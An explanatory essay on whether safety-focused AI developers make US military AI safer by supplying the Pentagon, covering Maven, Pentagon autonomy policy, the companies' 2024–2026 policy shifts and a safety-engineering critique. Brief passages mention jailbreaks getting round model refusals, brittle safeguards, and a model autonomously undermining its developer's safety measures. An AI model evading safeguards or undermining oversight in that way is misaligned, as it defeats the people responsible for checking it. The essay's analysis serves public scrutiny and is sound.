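# The argument that safety-focused AI developers improve military AI by taking part

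## How frontier AI developers came to work for the military

The United States military buys AI from a few companies, known as frontier developers, that train the most capable general-purpose models. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. At the start of 2024, OpenAI still had a published rule against military use of its models, and Google had one against building weapons. By July 2025, all four companies held contracts with the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025).

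Some of these companies, especially Anthropic, present themselves as unusually careful about safety. They and their allies defend the contracts partly with the participation argument, which holds that a careful developer does more for the safety of military AI by supplying the armed forces than by staying out. Critics answer that such a company lends its reputation to weakly tested systems without binding the military to anything.

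### What a general-purpose model does for a military

Armed forces already had AI built for single jobs, such as spotting vehicles in drone video. Anthropic's Claude is a foundation model, which the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes as one trained on massive datasets to perform general tasks. The same model can summarize intelligence reports, answer questions about documents, draft a plan or write code. The Pentagon has said it wants AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Cyber operations are another use, and one of OpenAI's first military projects was a set of cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

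The best documented case is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform that the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme to sift drone footage. Google left that programme in 2018 after its employees protested. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how the platform puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence onto one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models mark a possible target with a yellow box. The user can select it, compare the forces available to strike it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all on the same screen.

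Maven later added a layer of language models, which lets an analyst question the data in ordinary English, ask for possible courses of action, or look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, that language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it gives figures only for speed and staffing, not for error rates.

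The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Nobody outside the programme can say how much Claude shaped a given target list. The Decoder, relaying the Washington Post, reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other parts work together but does not itself recommend targets. Both accounts may be right, since the Post was describing the whole system and Defense One was describing only one component.

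A long list of targets does not win a war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) found no conclusive victory in sight nearly nine months after the first strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is decision-support software, not an autonomous weapon. It gathers information and proposes options, and a person decides. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can call it off. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although the machine may find and track the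 candidates, rank them and time the shot.

Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes how a US headquarters plans strikes. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use it to write orders for the units. Maven shortens several of these stages, but Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target.

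The person who approves a strike at the end of this chain depends on the information entered at the start. On the first day of the Iran war, a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and US intelligence maps did not show its conversion into a school, according to a preliminary assessment that Klare reports. Whether AI played any part is unclear, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the likelier cause. Defense One blames the pace of targeting, which it says exceeded the staff's ability to check. That goes further than the evidence, because an out-of-date map could have led to the same strike in a slower campaign. The case does show that people can select a target without anyone having verified it.

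Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't allow their models to be used in fully autonomous weapons. That rule would not prohibit anything described in the public accounts of Maven's work in Iran.

### Where a limit on use can sit

Law and Pentagon policy, the contract, or the technology itself can limit what the military does with a model.

The law of war applies whatever software a commander uses. Directive 3000.09 also requires that weapons with autonomous functions be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must test these weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must review them. Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt classes need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman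 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. It leaves "appropriate" undefined, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity that dates from the 2012 version. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior approval, nor do supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive calls for the services to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it gives no number and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds.

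The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, or any system that is not a weapon system. It also binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it therefore does not cover the CIA, which has taken an active part in armed drone operations abroad.

A language model that helps a planner sort targets does not seem to be a weapon system, and if it isn't, neither the double approval nor the directive's testing rules apply to it. The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, adopted in 2020, are broader and call for testing and assurance (evidence that a system is safe and reliable enough for a stated use) throughout the life of any AI capability. But the principles state an aim, and the directive's approval procedure applies only to weapons.

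A contract can restrict the use of an AI model more tightly than the law does. Each developer publishes a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its model, and can write those rules into a sales contract. In 2024, Anthropic's terms allowed the company to adjust its restrictions for particular agencies, for example to let them use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. The terms still prohibited weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. The Pentagon has since pressed for a standard of "any lawful use", which removes the developer's rules and leaves law and policy, including their gaps, as the only written limits.

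Technical safeguards are controls in or around the model, namely filters, monitoring of how people use it, and training that makes it refuse certain requests. A refusal takes effect immediately, without legal action, but it depends on the text of the request, and an order to tabulate coordinates may look the same whether it is for a strike or a relief flight. Monitoring requires the developer to see some of what happens on a classified network. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether his company's tools had played a part in the Minab strike, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

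### From prohibition to contract, 2024–2025

For some years, the developers' own rules had prevented much of this. In 2018, after the Project Maven protests, Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. OpenAI's usage policy explicitly prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare".

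OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy on January 10, 2024, without announcing the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed it. The new policy told users not to harm themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons. OpenAI first said it wanted to make the document clearer and more readable. A spokesman later added that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, including the DARPA project, and that the new wording allowed it to discuss such work.

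Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had worked with OpenAI, objected that the policy's emphasis had shifted from safety to legal compliance, and much warfare is legal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the new wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined. But the old ban may have been weaker than it looked, since OpenAI had declined in 2023 to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

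On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud, in an environment accredited for data up to the "secret" level. The uses they listed were processing large volumes of data, finding patterns, reviewing documents, and helping officials decide quickly "while preserving their decision-making authorities". This made Anthropic the first frontier developer on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Claude reached Maven through this arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that Meta's Llama model was also moving into defence use, in a version called Defense Llama that Scale AI offered.

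Less than a month later, on December 4, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, a maker of military hardware and software. They planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone attacks to help US forces detect, assess and respond to aerial threats in real time. This was again nominally decision support, since the models would process data and reduce operators' workload. But it was much closer to the use of force than document review is, and Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defence against incoming drones from senior approval.

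The announcement by Anduril (2024) presented the partnership as part of a race with China in which the United States must not lose ground. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the partnership would help the national security community "understand and responsibly use this technology". This is a short version of the participation argument, made by a company with a commercial interest in the partnership.

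Google withdrew its own pledge on February 4, 2025. In Google's *Responsible AI*, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. The post did not mention the promises on weapons and surveillance. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred the agency back to the post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google replaced the forbidden categories with a commitment to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess for itself whether the benefits of each piece of work "substantially outweigh potential risks".

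On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. (The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dates OpenAI's contract to June.) The money was for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks instead of answering one question at a time. CDAO (2025) expected the partnerships to give the military more experience with frontier models and the companies a better understanding of national security needs, but it did not name the missions.

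Anthropic's reputation for caution did not earn it a larger award. The Pentagon set the same ceiling for xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced a series of racist and antisemitic comments days earlier.

More than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, became public after The Intercept sued for them. The prototypes were to improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Under the agreements, the Pentagon could also brief the companies on missions and threats and give them datasets for testing. The companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of coming models, and Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI. This exchange of knowledge is a concrete way a careful developer might make military AI safer. The documents show what the companies agreed to provide, but not whether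 it changed what anyone at the Pentagon did.

The Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic broke down in February 2026 because the company would not accept "any lawful use" without its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. It also signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified networks. People disagree about whether a careful developer makes the military's use of AI safer by taking part rather than staying out.

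## The case for taking part

People who hold the participation argument seldom give every step of it. The fullest version is in the principles for national security partnerships that OpenAI published in July 2026. With the gaps filled from what Anthropic, Google and their allies have written since 2024, it runs like this:

1. Armed forces will use advanced AI whether or not any one company sells it to them.
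2. Some developers take more care than others over how their models behave and what customers do with them.
3. A supplier can influence how its customer uses the product.
4. Democracies must not fall behind autocracies in military AI.
5. Careful developers should therefore supply democratic militaries.

Premises 1 to 3 form the safety argument. If the Pentagon will use a language model to sort intelligence whatever Anthropic does, Anthropic's decision affects only whose model it uses and on what terms. A careful company that stays out gives up its say over those terms without preventing the use. The premise about autocracies is a reason for any company with a good model to supply the military, including a careless one.

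A military with the Pentagon's budget will certainly use some kind of AI. But the safety case also assumes that the military would get models about as good, about as soon, without the careful developer. Amodei (2026) came close to granting this about Anthropic in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, where he wrote that if the Pentagon dropped Claude, the company would help it move to another provider without disrupting operations. If a refusal would instead set the military back by a year, the careful developer is adding to the use of military AI, and any harm its model does counts against taking part.

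There is good evidence that developers differ in care, but little of it concerns the companies the Pentagon chooses between. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's refusals), a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The evidence comparing American companies with one another comes mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic said in July 2025 that its safety testing and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company's contract had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's.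 Comparing refusal rates would not settle which company takes more care, because they don't measure how often a model misreads an intelligence report.

OpenAI has given two accounts of its influence. Its principles present engagement as a way to help agencies find risks and write better guidance. But days after the Pentagon agreement, Altman warned employees that they would have little influence over how the military used the technology, according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. These accounts could both be true, since a company with no say in a particular strike may still shape the tool, the training of its users and the list of permitted uses. Amodei described Anthropic's role similarly when he wrote that it had never objected to particular military operations.

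### The developers' stated reasons

In public, the developers have talked mostly about strength. According to GZERO Media (2024), Altman's July 2024 op-ed in the Washington Post described a race between the United States, with a democratic vision of AI, and China and Russia, with an authoritarian one.

Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" followed in October 2024. Most of it is about how AI could improve medicine, economic growth and government. But he thought these benefits would come to nothing unless constitutional democracies prevailed, and he wanted AI to secure the West's military position, according to Daily Maverick (2024). He proposed a coalition of democracies to do this. The physicist Max Tegmark says that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, call this strategy the "entente". Tegmark considers it fundamentally flawed and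 contrary to US security interests. The magazine Current Affairs objected that it divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies.

The reasoning behind the coalition is clearest in Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. He argues that powerful AI would remove that check. It could also let one country dominate the others, because in his view only comparably powerful AI can defend against AI-designed drones and cyberattacks. Nuclear weapons might not deter such a country if AI helped it find its rivals' submarines. And since each generation of AI helps build the next, whoever leads may be hard to catch. Amodei is not sure that deterrence would fail, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

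Amodei concludes that democracies have to match and outclass autocracies militarily, and he gives this as the reason Anthropic supplies intelligence and defence agencies. By June 2026 he had a fuller plan for a coalition of democracies, which he set out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants its members to share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression at home, and other countries could join once they met the same standard.

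In these essays, care means limiting what developers supply to the military. Amodei compares AI-armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He would use AI for national defence except where that would make democracies resemble their autocratic adversaries. In his statement of February 26, 2026, he applies this rule to Anthropic's two red lines, for different reasons. He rejects mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are not reliable enough to run them, and he accepts that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence. After the break with the Pentagon, he told CBS News (*Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*) that Anthropic was still interested in working with the military within those limits.

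OpenAI has come closer to saying that its presence makes military AI safer. On October 24, 2024, the day the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, OpenAI (2024) wrote that democracies should keep the lead in AI and that American companies had an opportunity to set norms for its safe and responsible use in national security. The uses it suggested were mild, such as logistics, translation, and the study and reduction of civilian harm, and its ban on weapons development still stood. The July 2026 principles go much further, permitting offensive military operations and, subject to closer review, work on targeting. OpenAI attributes the change to new capabilities, better safeguards and a different threat environment. The argument for taking part assumes that a careful company stays careful, but a developer's idea of care can change considerably in under two years of working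 with the military.

When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement on February 28, 2026, it gave two reasons for signing. It said that the military needs strong models because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems, and that it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It also said it had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready. So safety was a condition of the deal, but OpenAI did not list safer military AI among its reasons.

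In its February 2025 explanation, Google said even less about military practice. It wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, nearly as pervasive as mobile phones, and that the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published frameworks for its safe use. It also cited global competition for AI leadership. The revised principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, as the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported, but Google did not argue that armed forces would use AI more safely because Google was their supplier. Google did say it would consider whether a project needed custom research or only widely available technology. That distinction matters here because a company that sells the military what anyone can buy adds little to the military's power, but probably also has little influence over its conduct.

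### A case that does not depend on careful companies

Some advocates of close work between governments and AI companies make no claim about the companies' virtue. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a paper for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, begins with what hostile states and groups might do with the most advanced models. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat, wrote it with the jurist Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jason Matheny of RAND.

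Zelikow and colleagues argue that a government can find out what an enemy's model might do only by drawing out the same dangerous abilities under controlled conditions, much as vaccine researchers work with live pathogens. They say governments lack the technical teams and infrastructure for this, and they see no prospect of public institutions matching the capital, workforce and knowledge of private companies in the foreseeable future. Governments will therefore have to rely on the companies, whose most advanced systems become part of the free world's defence industry, so the public has an interest in those companies growing and competing.

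None of this requires a company to be trustworthy. Zelikow and colleagues write that companies "should not grade their own homework", and they doubt that the labs have the incentive to do this defensive work, which is unlikely to be profitable. They want governments to develop enough expertise of their own to judge what the companies tell them. They also suggest that governments that help sustain these companies may ask them to accept public obligations in return. On this reasoning, safety comes from the state's ability to check its suppliers, so a less scrupulous company with a better model could be the more useful partner.

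The Hoover paper gives solid support to the premise about autocracies, but it doesn't make a case for the Pentagon's current uses of AI. Zelikow and colleagues expressly set aside how the US military should use AI or guide autonomous combat systems. A government might need Anthropic's help to study a biological threat without needing Claude in a targeting platform. The authors also now have closer ties to the industry. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will join it as chief global affairs officer, and Amodei thanks both Cuéllar and Matheny for comments on his June 2026 essay.

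### A safer military and a stronger one

When Anthropic announced its 2025 contract, it promised to "accelerate responsible AI adoption". The phrase combines the claim that faster adoption will make the military stronger with the claim that responsible adoption will make it safer.

Sometimes the same improvement makes a military both stronger and safer. An unreliable autonomous weapon endangers the soldiers near it as well as civilians, and Amodei gives both dangers as reasons for withholding Claude. A model that tells tanks from buses more accurately should hit more enemies and kill fewer bystanders. But Maven's speed, which makes the military stronger, reduces safety if a small staff produces targets faster than it can check them.

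Researchers could test whether a developer's participation makes the military stronger by comparing how fast and how well units work with and without its model, and how they fare against an opponent that also has AI. The evidence for safety would be rates of misidentification, unintended engagements and civilian deaths, and a record of uses that officials rejected because the system was not ready. The baseline should be the same forces using a rival's model, since the argument assumes that they would otherwise have one.

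Anthropic's *2028* argues that an American lead over China in AI would make AI development safer. In a close race, the company says, AI labs would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A lead of 12 to 24 months would relieve that pressure and give the United States more influence over AI safety in China. This is a reasonable argument about how companies develop and release models, though companies may not use the lead to be more cautious. The argument barely addresses the armed forces. To secure the lead, Anthropic proposes tighter controls on chip exports, action against Chinese labs that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and faster adoption of AI across democracies. Military sales are at most a small part of these proposals.

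### Five routes from presence to safer practice

The developers' statements suggest five ways a careful developer could make military AI safer. It could set limits in the contract, keep technical control of the deployment, provide expert staff and advice, set an example that rivals must match, and keep out a less careful supplier.

The military accepts a contract limit stricter than the law because it wants the product and risks losing it if it breaks the terms. Anthropic's exclusion of mass domestic surveillance shows why such a limit could matter. Amodei points out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life. If contract limits work, there should be terms stricter than the law, some way for the developer to learn of a breach, and at least one use that officials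 dropped or changed because of the terms. OpenAI, which obtained different terms, says it could end its contract if the government violated them. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, its two exclusions had not held back the military's use of its models. He meant that the limits barely burdened the Pentagon, but his statement would also be true if they had never prevented anything.

Technical control depends less on the customer's good faith. OpenAI says it provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, behind safeguards that it runs and updates itself. These include classifiers, which are programs that can flag or block forbidden requests. The company does not install its models on "edge" devices, which could include drones and aircraft, where a model could run outside the company's control. According to Fortune (2026), Altman told employees during the negotiations that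 OpenAI would also decide which models to deploy and where.

The evidence that this works would be logs of blocked requests, safeguards the company tightened after finding a problem, and tests in which people tried and failed to get forbidden help. Someone with a security clearance and no stake in the contract would have to inspect all this, because the supplier and the customer both gain from a good result. OpenAI also accepts in its principles that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments, which would weaken its control where mistakes could do the most harm.

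Developers also supply people and knowledge. OpenAI's agreement provides for engineers with security clearances to help the government, with cleared safety researchers also involved. Anthropic's 2025 contract covered exchanging performance data and operational feedback, and help in anticipating how adversaries might use AI. This may be the most plausible of the five routes, because a developer has seen its models fail in ways a new user would not expect. OpenAI's principles describe one such danger, that human reviewers may defer to the system's output or lack the time to assess it, making their approval a formality. The company commits to helping its government partners understand this risk and to designing tools that let people intervene.

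OpenAI has since offered similar help to the bodies that oversee national security agencies. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), it promised them $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products. It also plans to test tools that would let reviewers examine the inputs and outputs behind an AI-assisted decision.

If advice from developers improves military AI, there should be evidence of it, such as a deployment that officials postponed because the advisers thought the model wasn't ready, a test that they added, or an error rate that fell afterwards. OpenAI uses vaguer measures for its oversight programme. It will ask whether reviewers are better able to fulfil their obligations and whether the public has stronger reasons for trust, but it gives no baseline for either. Advice also helps only if the customer wants it. Amodei wrote in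 February 2026 that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Anthropic calls leading by example a "race to the top". In August 2025 it formed an advisory council of former senators and senior security officials, partly to support industry standards that would encourage such a race, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. The idea is that once one company proves the military will buy on strict terms, its rivals have to explain to their employees and the public why their own terms are weaker. OpenAI had a similar aim when it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company.

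If a careful developer's example influences its rivals, they should adopt comparable rules after it does and keep them when a customer objects. In time the Pentagon would put the rules into its standard contracts, or Congress would put them into law. OpenAI says in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that it supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman suggested in February 2026 that most of the field shared Anthropic's red lines, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). These statements are weak evidence of a race to the top, since the companies may have reached the same position independently or under pressure from their staff.

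Competition can also push standards down. In an open letter quoted by OPB, OpenAI and Google employees accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Google set a strict public example with its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance, but dropped it after OpenAI and Anthropic had moved into defence work.

The last way a safety-focused developer could improve military AI is by taking work that a less careful company would otherwise do. Altman appealed to this argument when he warned OpenAI's staff that xAI might tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want". If the argument is right, it should be possible to identify tasks that went to a stricter company and would otherwise have gone to a laxer one. But the Pentagon buys from several companies at once, and it bought from xAI even though more careful companies were available. The more careful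 companies might still win the most sensitive work by having better models. Checking this would require knowing which missions each company works on.

The comparison with a worse rival also sets a low standard. A company that measures itself only against xAI can keep loosening its terms and still justify signing, as long as it remains slightly stricter. The comparison conflicts with contract limits too, because a developer can insist on a restriction only if it is prepared to lose the sale, and losing the sale leaves the work to whoever demands fewer restrictions. Anthropic held to its two exclusions in February 2026 and lost its place. Before taking part, a careful developer has to decide whether keeping its conditions matters more to it than staying involved.

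## The objection from safety engineering

The case for taking part assumes that a developer's care makes the military's use of its model safer, which Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) dispute in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that frontier developers use "safety" in a different sense from engineers who approve reactors or aircraft, and that the military will end up with more dangerous systems if it accepts the developers' meaning.

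Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticized OpenAI's change of policy in 2024, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, where Sarah Myers West is a colleague. According to the institute, Khlaaf worked at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, while the company was developing ways to assess the risks of its coding tool Codex.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a system can be judged safe only for a particular use, and that someone has to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable in that use. In a democracy, they argue, the public should make that decision through its representatives and regulators, and engineers should then show that the system stays within the limit. They say that frontier developers skip the public decision and replace the engineers' proof with tests of what their models can do in general. Because the developers describe this work in the vocabulary of safety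 engineering, officials may believe that a model has met a military standard when nobody has shown that it has.

### How safe is safe enough?

To an engineer, a safe system is one that doesn't harm people, the environment or important equipment, whether it is failing or working as intended. No complex machine is free of risk, so the international guide that Khlaaf and Myers West cite defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk tolerance is their term for the amount of risk that a society or a person will put up with. The risk threshold is the level above which someone must act to reduce the risk, and below which people may accept it.

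Khlaaf and Myers West take their model from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors. Starr helped found probabilistic risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He had helped develop the "Little Boy" bomb, and he thought President Truman was right to use atomic weapons against Japan. Khlaaf and Myers West mention this history because AI developers now cite a race with China as a reason to adopt AI quickly, whereas Starr did not use the arms race to justify looser limits on risk.

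Starr thought that experts should estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, but that whether people should accept the risk depends on what they value. In a democratic society, he thought, the expert's role ended with the estimate, and he saw experts in decision-making positions as a sign of autocracy. He did propose thresholds for nuclear power, which regulators and the public could reject. He suggested an upper limit equal to the risks that people accept in ordinary life, about 100 deaths a year for every million people. He wanted designers to aim far lower, at about one-hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone.

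Starr also noticed that people add up harm in different ways. Many would say it is worse to disable one person for a year than 365 people for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same. A government that looks only at the total will treat the two as equal. Starr thought autocracies and military organizations relied too much on the total, whereas democracies also gave weight to what happens to each individual.

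The American military already has such thresholds. Its general standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and minimize the rest, and it defines what level of risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West are therefore asking the Pentagon to apply its own safety standards to language models.

### What counts as proof

Once there is a threshold, a safety case is the usual way to show that a system meets it. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, health services and people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted it.

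A safety case for a targeting aid might start with the claim that the software will present a protected building as a lawful target no more than once in a thousand times. The engineers would list hazards that could cause this error, such as an old map, a mistranslated phone call or a tired reviewer. For each hazard, they would describe the measure that reduces it and give test results showing that the measure works. They would also look for evidence against their claim. Feakins and colleagues stress that this work begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service.

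Much of the evidence comes from test and evaluation, verification and validation, which the Pentagon shortens to TEVV. Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that it does its job in the conditions where people will use it, without unacceptable risk. A translation program could pass verification on clean recordings but fail validation on intercepted calls in a local dialect over a bad line. For military equipment, validation includes war games, simulation and finally exercises with live forces. Testing continues after the equipment enters service.

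Safety integrity levels define the threshold numerically, as how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. Level 2 allows failure on 0.1% to 1% of demands, and level 4, the strictest, allows it on 0.001% to 0.01%. A function that fails on one demand in 1,000 works on the other 999, so it reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000.

Showing that a system meets such a level takes a lot of testing. Suppose a language model must warn planners whenever a proposed target has become a school, a clinic or some other protected site. If the model misses 1% of these sites, its chance of catching 300 in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if the model catches all 300 sites in a test, the team can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. In general, showing at this confidence that a failure rate is below *p* takes *n* trials without a failure,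 where (1 − *p*)^*n* is at most 0.05. When *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3/*p*, so a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials and one below 0.01% about 30,000. If the model misses one site, the number of trials needed to show a rate below 1% rises from about 300 to more than 470.

The table lists the levels as Khlaaf and Myers West set them out. The last column continues the illustration by giving the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a function's failure rate is below the maximum for its level.

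| Safety integrity level | Share of demands on which the function may fail | Factor by which it reduces risk | Failure-free trials (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | about 30,000 |

These trials count only if they resemble the real work, with outdated records, poor images, documents in Persian or Arabic, and an enemy who disguises things. They must also be independent. Testers learn much less from 300 similar schools in one city than from 300 varied sites. When the developer replaces the model with a new version, testers must restart the count unless someone can show that the new version behaves like the old one on this task.

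A model can work through 30,000 cases quickly, but it is hard to collect that many cases with known right answers. Testing the people who use the model also takes time, and their performance matters as much as the model's. If the model misses 1% of protected sites and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of those misses, together they miss 0.1%. If the reviewer has come to trust the model and catches only half, they miss 0.5%. A planner can't assume the 0.1% rate just because a person reviews the model's output.

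### What the developers offer instead

Developers usually compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A score of 99% gives a model's failure rate on questions like those in the benchmark, but not its failure rate at finding schools on a target list, because the benchmark isn't a sample of that work. The score also counts every wrong answer equally, although one mistake in a target list may be trivial and another may kill a hundred people. Khlaaf and Myers West compare benchmark testing with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against requirements for its use rather than certifying vehicles in general.

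Their main example is Gaza. They write that the Israeli military used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when identifying targets, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic. A mistake at that stage passes into the next. Another program estimated how many civilians an attack might affect by counting the mobile phones that nearby towers had detected, which left out young children and anyone whose battery had run down. The combined result could be badly wrong even if each tool might look tolerable alone.

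Developers also use red-teaming. In computer security, a red team stages an attack on an organization to test whether its staff notice and respond. In AI, the term now means trying to get harmful outputs from a model so that the developer can improve its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West think a military evaluation would need stress testing, in which engineers try inputs at the edge of what the system should handle. They add that the safeguards developers build after red-teaming have repeatedly proved brittle. Red-teaming can uncover faults, but because testers choose their prompts to cause trouble, the share that succeed is a poor measure of how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

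Khlaaf and Myers West's most specific complaint is about safety cases. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". They object that this is backwards, since a safety case shows that a system meets a target already set. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for dangerous capabilities, uses "affirmative cases" to support the claim that a model will not autonomously try to undermine the company's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that Anthropic neither quantifies this claim nor defines "catastrophe", "undermine" or "autonomously".

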